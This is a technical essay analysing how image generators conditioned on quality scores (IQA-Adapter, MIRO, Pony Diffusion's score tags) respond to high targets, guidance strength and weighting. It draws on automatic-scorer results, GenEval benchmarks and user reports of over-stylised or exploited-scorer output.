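The number λ sets the strength of the quality term. Abud and colleagues present it as a control during generation, so training presumably used the plain sum, with λ = 1. Their default of 0.5 would then halve the effect the adapter learned.

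Putting the quality tokens in with the text tokens, instead of in a separate term, cut the rank correlation between the requested score and the resulting picture's score from 0.97 to 0.26. The pictures still scored 8.31 per cent higher on average than the base model's, compared with 8.95 per cent for the full adapter. A model can therefore get nearly the whole gain in automatic scores while hardly responding to the requested score, so the gain alone is weak evidence that a quality label is working.

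Guidance at w = 7.5 amplifies the quality label along with the caption. An optional step called negative guidance gives the contrasting prediction a score of −δq. If the requested score is q = 2.33, the contrasting score is 0 (average) at δ = 0, −0.70 at the usual setting of δ = 0.3, and −2.33 (about the 1st percentile) at δ = 1. The difference between the requested and contrasting scores is twice as large at δ = 1 as at δ = 0.

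Abud and colleagues trained first on about 3 million captioned pictures from the CC3M collection, then on 170,000 pictures from LAION's web data with aesthetic scores above 6.5. For the adapter trained on LAION scores, the scores of the pictures it generated showed no significant correlation with the scores requested. Abud and colleagues suggest the second phase as the cause. It may have damaged the adapter because the LAION scores in that phase covered a very narrow range.

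### The gain inside the observed range

To request high quality, Abud and colleagues set the target to the 99th percentile of the scores in the training data. About one training picture in a hundred scored higher, so the request is near the top of the observed range but still within it.

Most of the adapters raised automatic quality scores by 7 to 9 per cent on average. Scores from the scorer that supplied an adapter's training labels rose little more than scores from the others, which counts against the idea that each adapter exploited the faults of one scorer. But ten of the fourteen scorers listed have versions trained on KonIQ-10k, a collection of 10,000 rated photographs, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

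People also preferred the high-target pictures. Abud and colleagues took 300 prompts from users of the website Lexica.art and generated four pictures for each, one from the base model and three from an adapter trained on LAION's scorer together with TOPIQ, a scorer of technical quality. The three targets were the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles. The 1,017 participants gave over 22,300 responses, and at least ten people judged each pair. The 99th-percentile picture beat the base model's for 60 per cent of prompts, lost for 32 per cent and tied for the rest. Across all comparisons, the win rate rose with the target.

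This is the best evidence that requesting a high score can produce better pictures. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement was in substance. Participants were told to consider clarity, contrast, brightness and colour saturation, several of which are surface markers, and to watch for defects such as extra fingers. They did not see the prompts, so a sharper picture of the wrong scene could win. The pictures were also generated with guidance at w = 7.5, so the result combines the effect of a target score inside the observed range with the effect of amplification.

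### When the adapter gets stronger

Abud and colleagues then kept the high target and tried nine values of λ from 0.05 to 1.0, using 300 prompts and three automatic scorers. Quality scores rose quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off near λ = 0.75. Above 0.9, artefacts appeared and the scores fell. With a low target, the scores fell steeply once λ passed about 0.4, so the adapter could make pictures worse much more easily than it could improve them. They recommend values between 0.5 and 0.75, though even at 0.75 they describe noticeable stylisation and added detail, particularly in hair and textures.

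If training did use λ = 1, the artefacts appear at roughly the strength used to train the adapter. Guidance would then be the more likely cause of the exaggeration, since it multiplies the adapter's effect after the network has made its predictions.

With λ at 1 or more and strong negative guidance, the adapter sometimes produced pictures that Abud and colleagues call "over-stylized". Most of the automatic scorers rated these pictures highly, but Abud and colleagues judged that the high ratings usually did not reflect a real improvement. They suggested that the adapter had exploited preferences shared by several scorers.

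The output fits the description of caricature, but the evidence that its substance failed to improve is the opinion of the adapter's developers. The user study above compared three targets with the base model, and a second study compared nine methods of improving pictures, but neither included a version with λ = 1 and δ = 1. Abud and colleagues show the over-stylised pictures as examples and do not report how often they occur. In the test of nine λ values, scores fell at the top of the scale, so high ratings for extreme pictures may be the exception or may depend on negative guidance. A blind comparison of the over-stylised pictures with ordinary high-target ones would address the main doubt without new training.

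### Sharpness, saturation and lost objects

At high adapter strength, the feature that gets exaggerated depends on which scorer the adapter was trained with. Adapters trained on TOPIQ often produced sharper images, while the LAION adapter tended to produce saturated, vibrant ones. Training on several scorers could combine these effects.

Strong guidance saturates pictures by itself, so saturated output from the LAION adapter alone would not show whether the scorer contributed. But Abud and colleagues used the same prompts and starting noise for every adapter, so if guidance alone were responsible, the TOPIQ pictures should be about as vivid. The difference suggests that the scorer contributes, though the researchers judged it by eye and did not report saturation measurements. The LAION adapter also barely responded to the requested score, so its colour may be a fixed style acquired in training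 rather than a response to a high target.

GenEval, the held-out measure here, is a benchmark in which a detection program checks whether a picture contains the objects named in the prompt. The table shows results for the base model and three adapters from the supplement to the conference version of *IQA-Adapter* (2025), along with a method that directly optimizes the score from a scorer called TReS. GenEval results are percentages. The FID rows compare generated images with real photographs from the MS COCO collection, and lower is better.

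| Measure | Base model | LAION adapter | TOPIQ adapter (KonIQ) | TOPIQ and LAION adapter | Direct push on TReS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval overall | 56.29 | 53.58 | 54.41 | 55.34 | 51.62 |
| Two requested objects present | 73.74 | 65.40 | 71.97 | 69.70 | 61.87 |
| Correct number of objects | 43.75 | 45.00 | 38.75 | 45.31 | 41.88 |
| FID, all photographs | 19.92 | 23.94 | 20.17 | 21.36 | 25.02 |
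| FID, top-rated tenth | 28.41 | 34.53 | 26.90 | 28.44 | 35.84 |

The LAION adapter had the lowest overall GenEval score of the 26 adapters, with its largest loss in pictures that needed two objects. Five adapters scored above the base model, the best at 56.76, so prompt accuracy often falls with an adapter, but not always.

Seventeen of the 26 adapters were less accurate than the base model at counting, and the TOPIQ adapter scored five points lower. Abud and colleagues attribute the weak counting to small details that some adapters add, which can increase the number of objects in the picture. The added detail is a surface marker that can make the picture wrong, for example by showing five birds when the prompt specifies four. The LAION adapter was slightly better than the base model at counting, so its low overall score must have another cause.

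The FID results strengthen the case against the LAION adapter. Most adapters were further than the base model from MS COCO as a whole. Abud and colleagues attribute this to the collection's mixed quality, since a model that makes only good pictures should move away from it. To test this, they compared the generated pictures with only the top-rated tenth of the photographs, and most adapters were then closer than the base model. The LAION adapter was further away on both measures. However, MS COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, so a shift towards painting or illustration would also increase the distance, even if the paintings were good.

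Other failures come from gaps in the scorers' training data. Most of the pictures were real photographs, which rarely show a hand with six fingers. A scorer may therefore not penalize the extra finger, and an adapter trained on its ratings would not learn to avoid it. The adapters also learned unintended associations. Requesting a low aesthetic score occasionally produced a watermark, probably because the training data contained many watermarked stock photographs with low scores.

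### Pushing on the scorer directly

IQA-Adapter learns from the ratings of finished pictures. Abud and colleagues compared it with gradient-based guidance, which uses the scorer during generation. At each step, the program calculates how small changes to the unfinished picture would affect its rating, then adjusts the picture in the direction that raises the rating fastest.

The two methods favour different pictures. Conditioning on a label aims at p(x | y), whereas gradient-based guidance, if every step used the same strength, would aim at roughly

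p(x) · f(x)^k,

where f(x) is the scorer's rating and k grows with the strength of the push. If the scorer mistakenly gives a very high rating to some odd pattern, the factor f(x)^k can make that pattern worth producing even though no training picture contained it.

Abud and colleagues found that pushing for higher scores on TReS or HYPER-IQA, another quality scorer, produced grids across the picture. Doing the same with TOPIQ added objects that drew the scorer's attention, and with NIMA, an aesthetic scorer, it filled the picture with fine detail and colour variations. The chosen scorer's ratings rose while most other scorers' ratings fell, a divergence that a held-out measure should reveal.

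Three scorers, including LAION's, were exceptions. LAION's ratings rose even when the program was aiming for higher ratings from unrelated scorers. Abud and colleagues take this as a sign that the three are unstable and easy to fool. A rise in the LAION score therefore does little to confirm an improvement made with another scorer.

In the second user study, more than 850 people compared pictures for 50 prompts, and of the nine methods, they liked the gradient-based one least. The adapter trained on TOPIQ and LAION beat the base model and most of the other methods, but did slightly worse than DiffusionDPO, which retrains the image model to favour preferred pictures. The best results came from combining the adapter with DiffusionDPO or with a program that rewrites prompts. Human ratings therefore confirmed that direct gradient-based optimisation had gone wrong, but they have not confirmed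 the same for the over-stylised adapter pictures.

### Above the 99th percentile

Abud and colleagues describe targets only from the 1st to the 99th percentile, so their experiments do not test what the adapter would produce for a score above every training label. The over-stylised pictures came from amplifying a target within the training range.

The adapter's design gives some reason to expect a limited effect. The module that converts a score q into tokens computes q·a + b, where a and b are learned lists of numbers, then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the resulting list's average and divides by its standard deviation. As q increases, b matters less and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the growth of q·a, so the tokens approach a fixed limit.

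Suppose a and b, with their averages removed, have equal length and are perpendicular. The angle between the normalised list and b is then the arctangent of q. This angle is about 67 degrees at the 99th percentile (q = 2.33), 78 degrees at twice that request and 87.5 degrees at ten times that request. No request can push it past 90 degrees. The real angles depend on the learned values, but there is always a limit. Raising λ or the guidance scale has no such limit, because both multiply the effect after the tokens have been made.

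The pictures seem to change slowly near the top of the range. For the HYPER-IQA adapter, Abud and colleagues measured how much pictures differed between target levels, and those for the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles were the closest to one another. A target of 11 on a scale that ends at 8 might therefore give much the same picture as a target of 8. But the network was not trained on the token for an out-of-range score, so the token's effect could be strange even if it is small. Abud and colleagues have released the adapters' weights, so an experimenter could test this by keeping λ and w fixed, doubling q, and measuring saturation, sharpness and GenEval accuracy.

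## MIRO, an image model given seven scores at once

IQA-Adapter adds a quality score to an image model after training. MIRO, which a French group presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, takes seven scores as inputs from the start of training. The group also trained a separate model on each score alone, so the results show the effect of requesting the highest beauty score with and without other scores.

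### From one score to seven

MIRO grew out of Coherence-Aware Diffusion, which Dufour, Besnier and colleagues designed to make use of web pictures with poor captions (*Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, 2024). They used a CLIP model to score how well each picture fitted its caption, sorted the pictures into eight bins of equal size, and gave the network the bin number, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The network could then learn to ignore a caption labelled 0 and still learn from the picture. For guidance, they contrasted a prediction labelled 1 with one labelled 0. As the requested score rose from 0 to 1, the pictures fitted their prompts better and FID improved.

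In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) replaced the single match score with seven scores for each of 16 million captioned pictures. The aesthetic score comes from LAION's predictor. A CLIP score and VQAScore measure how well the picture fits the caption. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 predict human preferences, and SciScore estimates scientific plausibility.

For each scorer, the researchers sorted the scores of a sample of training pictures and divided them into B bins of equal size. They do not give the value of B. A picture's label for that scorer is its bin number, from 0 to B − 1. Each of the seven labels becomes a token, which the network processes with the caption's tokens. The network learns p(x | c, s), the distribution of pictures x given the caption c and the list of seven labels s. The released software rescales the labels so that 0 is the bottom bin and 1 is the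 top.

By default, guidance contrasts a request for the top bin on every score, s⁺, with a request for the bottom bin on every score, s⁻:

v̂ = v(x, c, s⁻) + w[v(x, c, s⁺) − v(x, c, s⁻)],

where v is the network's prediction. The paper's own guidance setting is w − 1. Dufour and colleagues offer a proof that this formula draws pictures from the density

p(x | c, s⁺) · [p(s⁺ | x, c) / p(s⁻ | x, c)]^(w − 1).

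This density describes the direction of the push, which is towards pictures much more likely to have top labels than bottom ones. As with ordinary guidance, the finished pictures may not follow the density exactly.

### No bin above the top one

MIRO gives the same label to a picture that barely enters the top bin and to the best picture in the collection. The bins cover every possible score, so even a picture better than any in the data would fall in the top bin, and a user cannot request an out-of-range target. The top bin may also be a modest target. If MIRO had eight bins, as its predecessor did, requesting the top one would mean asking for the best 12.5 per cent of pictures, whereas IQA-Adapter's high target was the 99th percentile.

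A programmer could still enter a bin number past the end. But the network receives each number as a set of sines and cosines, which stay between −1 and 1, so the input would not obviously continue a trend. The network would also not have learned any meaning for that number. Within the range of labels, the only way to steer generation more strongly toward the requested scores is to raise w.

One experiment comes close to testing a more demanding top label. Dufour and colleagues trained a version of MIRO with 64 bins and divided the upper end again, which seems to have made the top bin narrower. Its pictures had a higher aesthetic score than the standard version's (6.40 against 6.28) but a lower GenEval score (54 against 57). These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they are in the same direction as the much larger differences between models trained on different scores.

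### Beauty alone, and beauty among seven

GenEval is again the main held-out measure, since none of the models received labels from it. Its 553 prompts ask for one object, two objects, a specific number of objects, a colour, a position, or particular colours on particular objects, and the overall score averages the success rates in these six categories. GenEval doesn't measure beauty, so a garish picture passes a prompt for four birds if the detector finds four birds.

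ImageReward estimates how much people would like a picture as a response to its prompt, and its values can be negative. It is a held-out measure for the model trained only on aesthetic scores, but not for MIRO, which was trained with ImageReward labels. The aesthetic and ImageReward columns below show averages over a separate set of prompts, PartiPrompts.

| Scores used in training | Aesthetic | ImageReward | GenEval overall | One object | Counting |
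| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 5.18 | 0.52 | 52 | 94 | 49 |
| Aesthetic only | 6.65 | 0.00 | 33 | 74 | 24 |
| ImageReward only | 5.31 | 1.04 | 57 | 97 | 56 |
| CLIP only | 5.04 | 0.73 | 57 | 97 | 57 |
| All except aesthetic | 5.05 | 1.03 | 63 | 97 | 62 |
| All seven (MIRO) | 6.28 | 1.06 | 57 | 92 | 55 |

The aesthetic-only model gained 1.47 points on the score it learned from but scored worse on both held-out measures. It failed about a quarter of the time when asked for a single object, and its success rate at counting halved. This fits the definition of caricature better than any result measured with IQA-Adapter, whose LAION version lost less than three points on GenEval.

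The other six single-score models all reached between 56 and 58 on GenEval, above the baseline, so training on one score is not harmful in itself. The aesthetic score differs in that it ignores the caption. A model can therefore score well on it with a beautiful picture of the wrong thing.

The comparison may exaggerate the harm, however. The paper's guidance formula contrasts two predictions with the same caption, so it amplifies only the effect of the scores. CLIP and ImageReward scores partly reflect how closely the picture follows the caption, so guidance on them strengthens that too, while guidance on an aesthetic score does not. The baseline has no scores to contrast, so it presumably used ordinary guidance, which amplifies the caption's effect directly. Text-to-image models follow prompts poorly without guidance, so part of the fall from 52 to 33 could come from missing caption guidance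 rather than the request for beauty.

That objection depends on how the program treats the caption. In the documentation for their code, Dufour and colleagues describe the low targets as passing through an "unconditional branch", which suggests that the program removes the caption from the contrasting prediction. If so, every model had caption guidance, and most of the fall must come from the request for beauty.

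Using seven scores also helped with a different training set. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, applied the method to a model trained only on ImageNet. GenEval rose by five points and ImageReward rose from −0.12 to 0.29, a smaller improvement than in the original experiment.

### Lowering the aesthetic target

Dufour and colleagues trained another seven-score MIRO model in which half the captions were long descriptions written by a language model. In a second comparison, they varied only this model's aesthetic target and kept the other six at 1, which avoids the problem of caption guidance.

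| Measure | Aesthetic target 1 | Aesthetic target 0.625 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic score | 6.28 | 5.24 |
| ImageReward | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| GenEval overall | 68 | 75 |
| Two objects | 73 | 79 |
| Counting | 61 | 71 |
| Position | 46 | 58 |

As the aesthetic target rose from 0 to 1, the pictures' aesthetic score rose throughout, from 3.7 to 6.3. GenEval peaked at a target of 0.625 and then fell. A CLIP score from OpenAI's model, which supplied no training labels directly, peaked earlier, at a target of 0.375. This pattern, which Goodhart's law describes, occurred entirely within the observed range.

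Lowering the target to 0.625 improved the GenEval score but gave up about four fifths of the aesthetic gain. The gain is measured against a model with the same captions and no quality labels, which had an aesthetic score of 4.96.

Dufour and colleagues chose 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval result, so the figure of 75 is slightly inflated. But their evaluation script generates four pictures for each of the 553 prompts, and with that many pictures the score should vary by chance by only a point or two, so the seven-point difference is probably real.

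It is less certain that beauty itself interferes with accuracy. The training pictures came from Conceptual 12M and a subset of LAION with aesthetic scores of at least 6.0. If Conceptual 12M supplied the 12 million pictures in its name, LAION supplied about a quarter of the total, and its pictures would dominate the highest aesthetic bins. Asking for an aesthetic score of 1 would then also mean asking for whatever else distinguishes the LAION pictures, perhaps including less literal captions. The network could have learned to follow captions more loosely when the aesthetic score is high, much as its forerunner learned to discount captions labelled as poor matches.

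### Target or guidance

In the paper's appendix comparing guidance strengths, all the models did best at settings of about 5 to 7, which correspond to w from 6 to 8 in the formula above. Weaker guidance had too little effect, and much stronger guidance produced oversaturated, poorer pictures. The aesthetic-only model reached its score of 6.65 at a setting of 7, which the published evaluation commands also use.

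These plots cover six automatic scores but omit GenEval, so no published figure gives the accuracy of a top aesthetic target at w = 1, where guidance does not amplify it. Lowering the target from 1 to 0.625 at fixed guidance improved accuracy, so the harm depends on the target. But because the contrasting aesthetic target stayed at 0, this change also narrowed the gap that guidance multiplies. The comparison therefore changed both the target and how strongly guidance pushed toward it.

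Every LAION picture in the training set had an aesthetic score of at least 6.0, so MIRO's average of 6.28 is ordinary for a picture near the top of the data. Guidance has not pushed MIRO's average aesthetic score past those of the training pictures. The aesthetic-only model's average of 6.65 is more unusual, because only about one in twenty of the English-captioned LAION pictures that scored 6 or more reached 6.5. Its average picture therefore outscored nearly all of them. The target seems to account for most of the aesthetic level in MIRO, while amplification probably pushed the aesthetic-only model further than its top label required.

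MIRO's software lets users set the high and low targets for each score independently, so an experiment could separate the effect of the aesthetic target from that of guidance more cleanly. An experimenter could set both aesthetic targets to 1 and leave the other six scores contrasted at 1 and 0. The model would still be asked for a high aesthetic score, but guidance would no longer amplify that request. If GenEval then rose from 68 towards 75, amplification would be the main cause of the damage, whereas if it stayed near 68, the main cause would be the target itself.

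### Whether seven scores prevent exploitation

Dufour and colleagues call it reward hacking when a model raises one score at the expense of overall quality. On the method's project page, they say that conditioning on several scores "naturally prevents this". In one of the paper's headings, they make the weaker claim that it mitigates the problem, which fits the results better.

The constraint comes from pictures that have to satisfy several scorers at once. If the scores are independent once the picture and caption are fixed, the logarithm of the ratio in the guidance density is a sum with one term for each scorer:

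log[p(s⁺ | x, c) / p(s⁻ | x, c)] = Σⱼ log[p(sⱼ⁺ | x, c) / p(sⱼ⁻ | x, c)].

Suppose a golden glow adds 2 to the aesthetic term but hides one of the requested birds, lowering the CLIP, VQAScore and ImageReward terms by 1 each. The sum falls by 1, so guidance pushes the image away from the glow, whereas guidance on the aesthetic term alone would push the image towards it.

Results from models trained with one score missing support this account. GenEval fell from 57 to 51 without ImageReward and to 52 without VQAScore. The aesthetic score stayed near 6.2 in both cases, so these models still produced attractive pictures but followed the prompts less well. The full model kept about three quarters of the aesthetic-only model's gain in beauty and scored above the baseline on GenEval.

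Removing the aesthetic score raised GenEval from 57 to 63, so the other six scores had only partly offset the damage from the aesthetic target. Selecting finished pictures by aesthetic score had a similar effect. Dufour and colleagues generated 128 pictures for each prompt with the model trained on partly synthetic captions. When they kept the picture with the highest aesthetic score, the average aesthetic score rose from 6.28 to 6.81 and GenEval fell from 68 to 63. Selecting by ImageReward instead raised GenEval to 75.

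When a surface marker raises several scores and lowers none, nothing offsets the gain. Suppose the glow hides nothing and adds 0.5 to each of the aesthetic, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 terms. The sum rises by 2, as much as the aesthetic term alone added in the earlier example. With the paper's guidance setting at 7, the ratio alone multiplies the glowing picture's density by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A fifth scorer that rewards the glow would strengthen the exaggeration.

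Seven scorers can therefore give less protection than their number suggests. Dufour and colleagues give a formula for the effective number of independent scores, based on how strongly the scores vary together. For seven equally variable scores with the same correlation r between every pair, it reduces to 7/(1 + 6r²). At a correlation of 0.5, the seven scores are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and at 0.8 they are equivalent to 1.4. Dufour and colleagues do not report the effective number for MIRO, but infer from the model's success that its scores are diverse enough. At least three of the scorers (aesthetics, caption match and PickScore) use CLIP-type models to encode the picture, so they may miss the same flaws.

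They also argue that correlations hardly affect guidance when the high and low bins are equally extreme. But their calculation covers only correlations that remain after the picture is fixed. If vivid colour raises all the preference scores, it raises each score's term in the sum, and the calculation does not cover that effect.

The experiments could easily miss this kind of exaggeration. Dufour and colleagues report no human ratings of MIRO's pictures and no measurements of saturation, and four of the automatic scores in their main table also supplied MIRO's training labels. GenEval can detect a missing bird but not excess colour. They do report oversaturation in all the models, including MIRO, at very strong guidance, but guidance alone can cause that. In the released model's card, *MIRO (main)* (2026), they warn that conditioning on the scores can sharpen the scorers' biases, and the paper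 mentions standards of beauty, race and gender roles. If the preference scorers all favour the same kind of face, combining them would make that kind of face more likely, and the scores for caption match probably wouldn't counteract this.

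## The score tags of Pony Diffusion

IQA-Adapter and MIRO take quality scores as numbers, but Pony Diffusion takes them as words in the prompt. Pony Diffusion is a family of image models for drawing cartoon, anime and animal characters. Users of version 6 begin a prompt with score_9 and several similar tags. Hobbyists have written a lot about how these tags change a picture, but very few people have measured the effects.

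### How a rating became a word

AstraliteHeart, founder of PurpleSmartAI, made version 6 of Pony Diffusion by retraining SDXL on about 2.6 million pictures. Some early versions took their quality labels from votes on picture-sharing sites. AstraliteHeart explains in *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* that these votes were unreliable because people vote for favourite characters as well as for good drawing, and because a score of 100 can mean the top 1 per cent on one site and an average picture on another.

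AstraliteHeart therefore rated about 20,000 pictures by hand from 1 to 5, then trained a model to predict these ratings from CLIP's encoding of a picture. AstraliteHeart used this model to rate the remaining pictures and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each rating became a tag in the picture's caption, so a top picture's caption might begin "score_9, a cute pony".

Accounts of this process differ. Stable Diffusion Art's *Pony Diffusion XL v6 prompt tags*, a tutorial, says that the creator ranked the training pictures manually. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6* says only that the ranking follows the author's personal preferences. AstraliteHeart says that the manual ranking covered the 20,000 pictures and the scorer rated the rest. Even if all the hand-rated pictures went into version 6, they made up less than 1 per cent of its training data, so score_9 records a program's estimate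 of one person's taste.

The scorer has known faults. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, AstraliteHeart writes that CLIP's measure of how good a picture looks sometimes differs from people's judgment, and calls CLIP a major cause of the odd contrast and plastic-like shading in early AI pictures. An alternative scorer without CLIP did worse. According to *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, a few similar ratings for pictures with similar poses made the scorer rank those poses too highly, whatever else the picture contained. AstraliteHeart added more ratings to correct this, but new errors kept appearing.

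### Why version 6 needs six tags

In version 5, each picture had a single tag for its rating. For version 6, AstraliteHeart also wanted users to be able to request anything rated 80 per cent or better, so the captions listed every threshold a picture had passed. A picture in the top band had six tags, from score_9 and score_8_up down to score_4_up. A picture in the next band had five, from score_8 and score_7_up down to score_4_up.

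The network nearly always saw score_9 with the same five other tags and learned to associate the whole string with good pictures. AstraliteHeart compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. AstraliteHeart noticed the problem only after more than half the training was over, and shorter tags introduced after that had less effect. PurpleSmartAI says that score_9 still works alone, but much more weakly than the full string.

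Only top-band pictures had all six tags in their training captions, which implies that adding score_4_up to a prompt makes it match those captions more closely rather than lowering the target. A user guide, *Prompting for score_*, instead explains the six tags as a request for every picture from 40 to 100 per cent. Stable Diffusion Art's comparison of one, three, four and six tags fits the caption-based explanation, though it used only one prompt. The tutorial reports that score_9 alone usually does poorly and that a prompt needs at least three tags, after which the best number is a matter of judgement.

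The full string targets the top of the quality range seen in training. A user could type score_10, but no training caption contained it, so the model would have to interpret it as unfamiliar text.

### Rated tags and praise words

Users were adding praise to prompts before Pony Diffusion existed. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) calls such phrases quality boosters, and its examples include "masterpiece", "award-winning" and "trending on artstation", a reference to a website where artists show their work. In a model trained on ordinary web captions, the effect of "masterpiece" depends on which pictures had that word in their captions, not on ratings of quality. Those pictures might include photographs of old paintings and advertisements for posters.

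In another model, the same word can be a label based on ratings. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained an anime model on pictures from Danbooru, a site whose users tag and score illustrations. They grouped the pictures by score and labelled each group with a phrase.

| Phrase in the caption | Position in the ranking, from the bottom |
| --- | --- |
| worst quality | lowest 8 per cent |
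| bad quality | 8 to 20 per cent |
| average quality | 20 to 60 per cent |
| good quality | 60 to 82 per cent |
| best quality | 82 to 92 per cent |
| masterpiece | top 8 per cent |

Park and colleagues calculated the percentiles within a moving window instead of over the whole collection, because typical scores had changed over the years and differed between types of content. In Illustrious, "masterpiece" means roughly the top 8 per cent by votes. The popular prompt "masterpiece, best quality" combines the labels of two neighbouring bands, and presumably no training picture had both. Users can infer little about what "masterpiece" does in plain SDXL from how well it works in Illustrious.

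### What a heavier tag does

Many programs let users give extra weight to part of a prompt. Writing (score_9:1.5) sets the tag's weight to 1.5, and in a common notation each pair of parentheses multiplies the weight by 1.1. Hugging Face's *Weighting prompts* describes a simple method in which the program scales up the phrase's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the phrase inside the model.

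In the image network's attention step, each part of the picture has a query q, and each token has a key k and a value v. Leaving out a constant, a token's share of attention is proportional to exp(q · k), and the token contributes that share of its v to the picture. In SDXL the key and value are proportional to the embedding, so multiplying the embedding by 1.5 multiplies both by 1.5.

Suppose that two tokens each have q · k = 1. They get half the attention each, and each contributes 0.5v. If one of them has a weight of 1.5, its share becomes

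e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^1) = 0.62,

and its contribution becomes 0.62 × 1.5v = 0.93v, which is nearly double. If q · k is negative, a heavier weight reduces the token's share instead. The user guide's claim that roses with a weight of 1.3 will show up 30 per cent more is therefore not literally true.

Writing (score_9:1.5) amplifies the tag's effect but doesn't request a higher score, because the tag's meaning still comes from the same top-band pictures. The training captions presumably had no added weights, so no training picture was paired with an enlarged embedding. The user guide recommends weights between 0.7 and 1.5 and warns that extreme values can distort the picture. Guidance further amplifies the tag's effect, along with that of the rest of the prompt.

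Repeating a word is a cruder way to emphasise it. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) tested prompts in which descriptive words appeared once, twice, three times and five times. Repetition often had no effect, or an effect unrelated to the word's meaning. Repeating "minimalist" removed detail from the background, and at five repetitions it began to alter the subject as well. That looks like exaggeration of a style, but the experiment did not involve rated tags.

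### Reports of a uniform look

The evidence on how the score tags affect style consists of reports from people who made or used the models. AstraliteHeart writes that the tags "have some bias in them" and suggests trying prompts without them when using a style LoRA, a small set of added weights that teaches a model a particular style. *Pony Diffusion V6 XL Prompting Resources and Info*, a user's notes, reports that the model leans towards Western-style art, especially with the score tags, and does so less at lower scores.

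The strongest complaints come from discussions of Anima, a 2026 anime model by CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org trained on pictures labelled with the scorer from Pony Diffusion version 7. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, a user called shiboishi blames the high tags for a recognisable "slop" look, slang for generic AI pictures, and says that they overpower artist tags and destroy the intended shading. Lower tags such as score_6 reduce the look, but in shiboishi's experience they also make anatomy or composition worse. The complaint about artist tags must concern Anima or models that others built on version 6, because AstraliteHeart removed artists' names from the captions used for the original version 6.

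In *Potential selection bias in the dataset scoring pipeline (ai-generated tag behavior)*, another user, VOIDER, informally tested the scorer on pictures generated with Anima, some with the tag "ai-generated" in the prompt and some with guidance pushing away from that tag. The Pony scorer and a second aesthetic scorer both rated the pictures made with the tag higher. If this holds more generally, score_9 will tend to accompany an artificial look even when the scorer is working as designed.

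VOIDER suspected that such scorers had also filled Anima's training data with AI pictures. The developer replied that the Pony scorer had only labelled pictures already in the collection, and that just 230 of them had the "ai-generated" tag. VOIDER answered that many AI pictures don't have that tag. The look could arise without AI pictures in the data, since a scorer that gives smooth shading high ratings would do the same for human drawings.

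Other users in the discussion disagreed about the size of the effect. One steered a model derived from Anima away from score_9 and got pictures that looked less like plastic 3D renders but had the same mistakes in hands and feet. This user still preferred the original pictures. Another user saw little effect.

CircleStone Labs defends the tags as optional. It left them out of captions half the time during training, so the network also learned to work without them. But its model card, *Anima*, recommends score_7 rather than score_9 for ordinary use. For Anima-Aesthetic, a version further trained only on high-quality pictures, it advises against score tags altogether because they "can push it too hard into slop territory". This warning is more persuasive than the complaints, since the company chose to include the tags and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults. Similarly, NovelAI,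 which sells access to an anime image generator, says in its *Tutorial* that its aesthetic tags make pictures prettier but also push them towards a style that may clash with the prompt.

### What a controlled test would need

A uniform look doesn't prove that a model exaggerates. If the pictures in the top band already resemble one another, because one person's taste determined the ratings, a model that has learned p(x | score_9) accurately will produce similar pictures too. The output is caricature only if it has more of the shared look than the top-band pictures do, with no improvement in substance. Guidance also reduces variety, with or without a score tag.

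Anima would suit a test because it has artist tags and nine score tags, and its training included captions without scores. An experimenter could generate images from the same prompts and starting noise with no score tag, score_5, score_7 and score_9, keeping the guidance scale fixed. Another set should use a meaningless tag of similar length as a control, because any added text can change a picture. Heavier weights on score_9 should be tested separately, to distinguish the effect of requesting a higher score from the effect of amplifying the tag.

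Raters who don't know which tags produced a picture could then try to match it to the requested artist and count its anatomical errors. A program that encodes style could measure how much pictures from different prompts resemble one another, and compare that with how much the training pictures labelled score_9 do. Testing whether the tags also affect pictures made without them, as VOIDER suspects, would require training a second model on the same data with no score tags. VOIDER asked CircleStone Labs for that experiment.

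Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of either kind. The nearest academic work concerns a different scorer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to predict human preferences penalise art that deliberately departs from conventional beauty. One such model, HPSv3, scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23 and AI clip-art at about 10 to 15. This supports the users' suspicion that a scorer can rate a generic polished look above distinctive art, but it isn't evidence of what score_9 does.

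### Version 7 and later models

AstraliteHeart's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* describes a plan to make score_9 work alone in the next version and to improve the ratings by asking people to choose between pairs of pictures. AstraliteHeart also added 10,000 ratings, mainly to cover realistic photographs. The scoring method otherwise stayed much the same, but almost everything else changed. Version 7 uses a different base model, AuraFlow, and about 10 million training pictures, and it replaces CLIP with T5 as the text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings.

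The score tags became much weaker. The model card, *Pony V7*, warns that score_9 won't necessarily improve the result on some prompts. AstraliteHeart found that parts of the description could determine the style regardless of the rest of the prompt. The word "portrait", for example, produced a photographic look that even strong style tags could not change, and score tags were overridden in the same way. AstraliteHeart's working theory is that the model had not learned to separate content from style, perhaps because of T5, too little training and uniformly long captions. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

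Version 7 also introduced style tags. A program sorted the training pictures into 2,048 groups by style, and AstraliteHeart removed those with too little diversity, leaving about 1,800. According to *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*, users had relied on score tags partly because the Pony models offered no artist tags and little other control over style. That may explain some of the complaints about version 6, where asking for quality was also the easiest way to get a consistent style. The style tags were meant to let users ask for style separately from quality, but like the score tags, they had limited effect in version 7. AstraliteHeart planned a version 7.1 with more varied captions and longer training to strengthen both kinds of tag.

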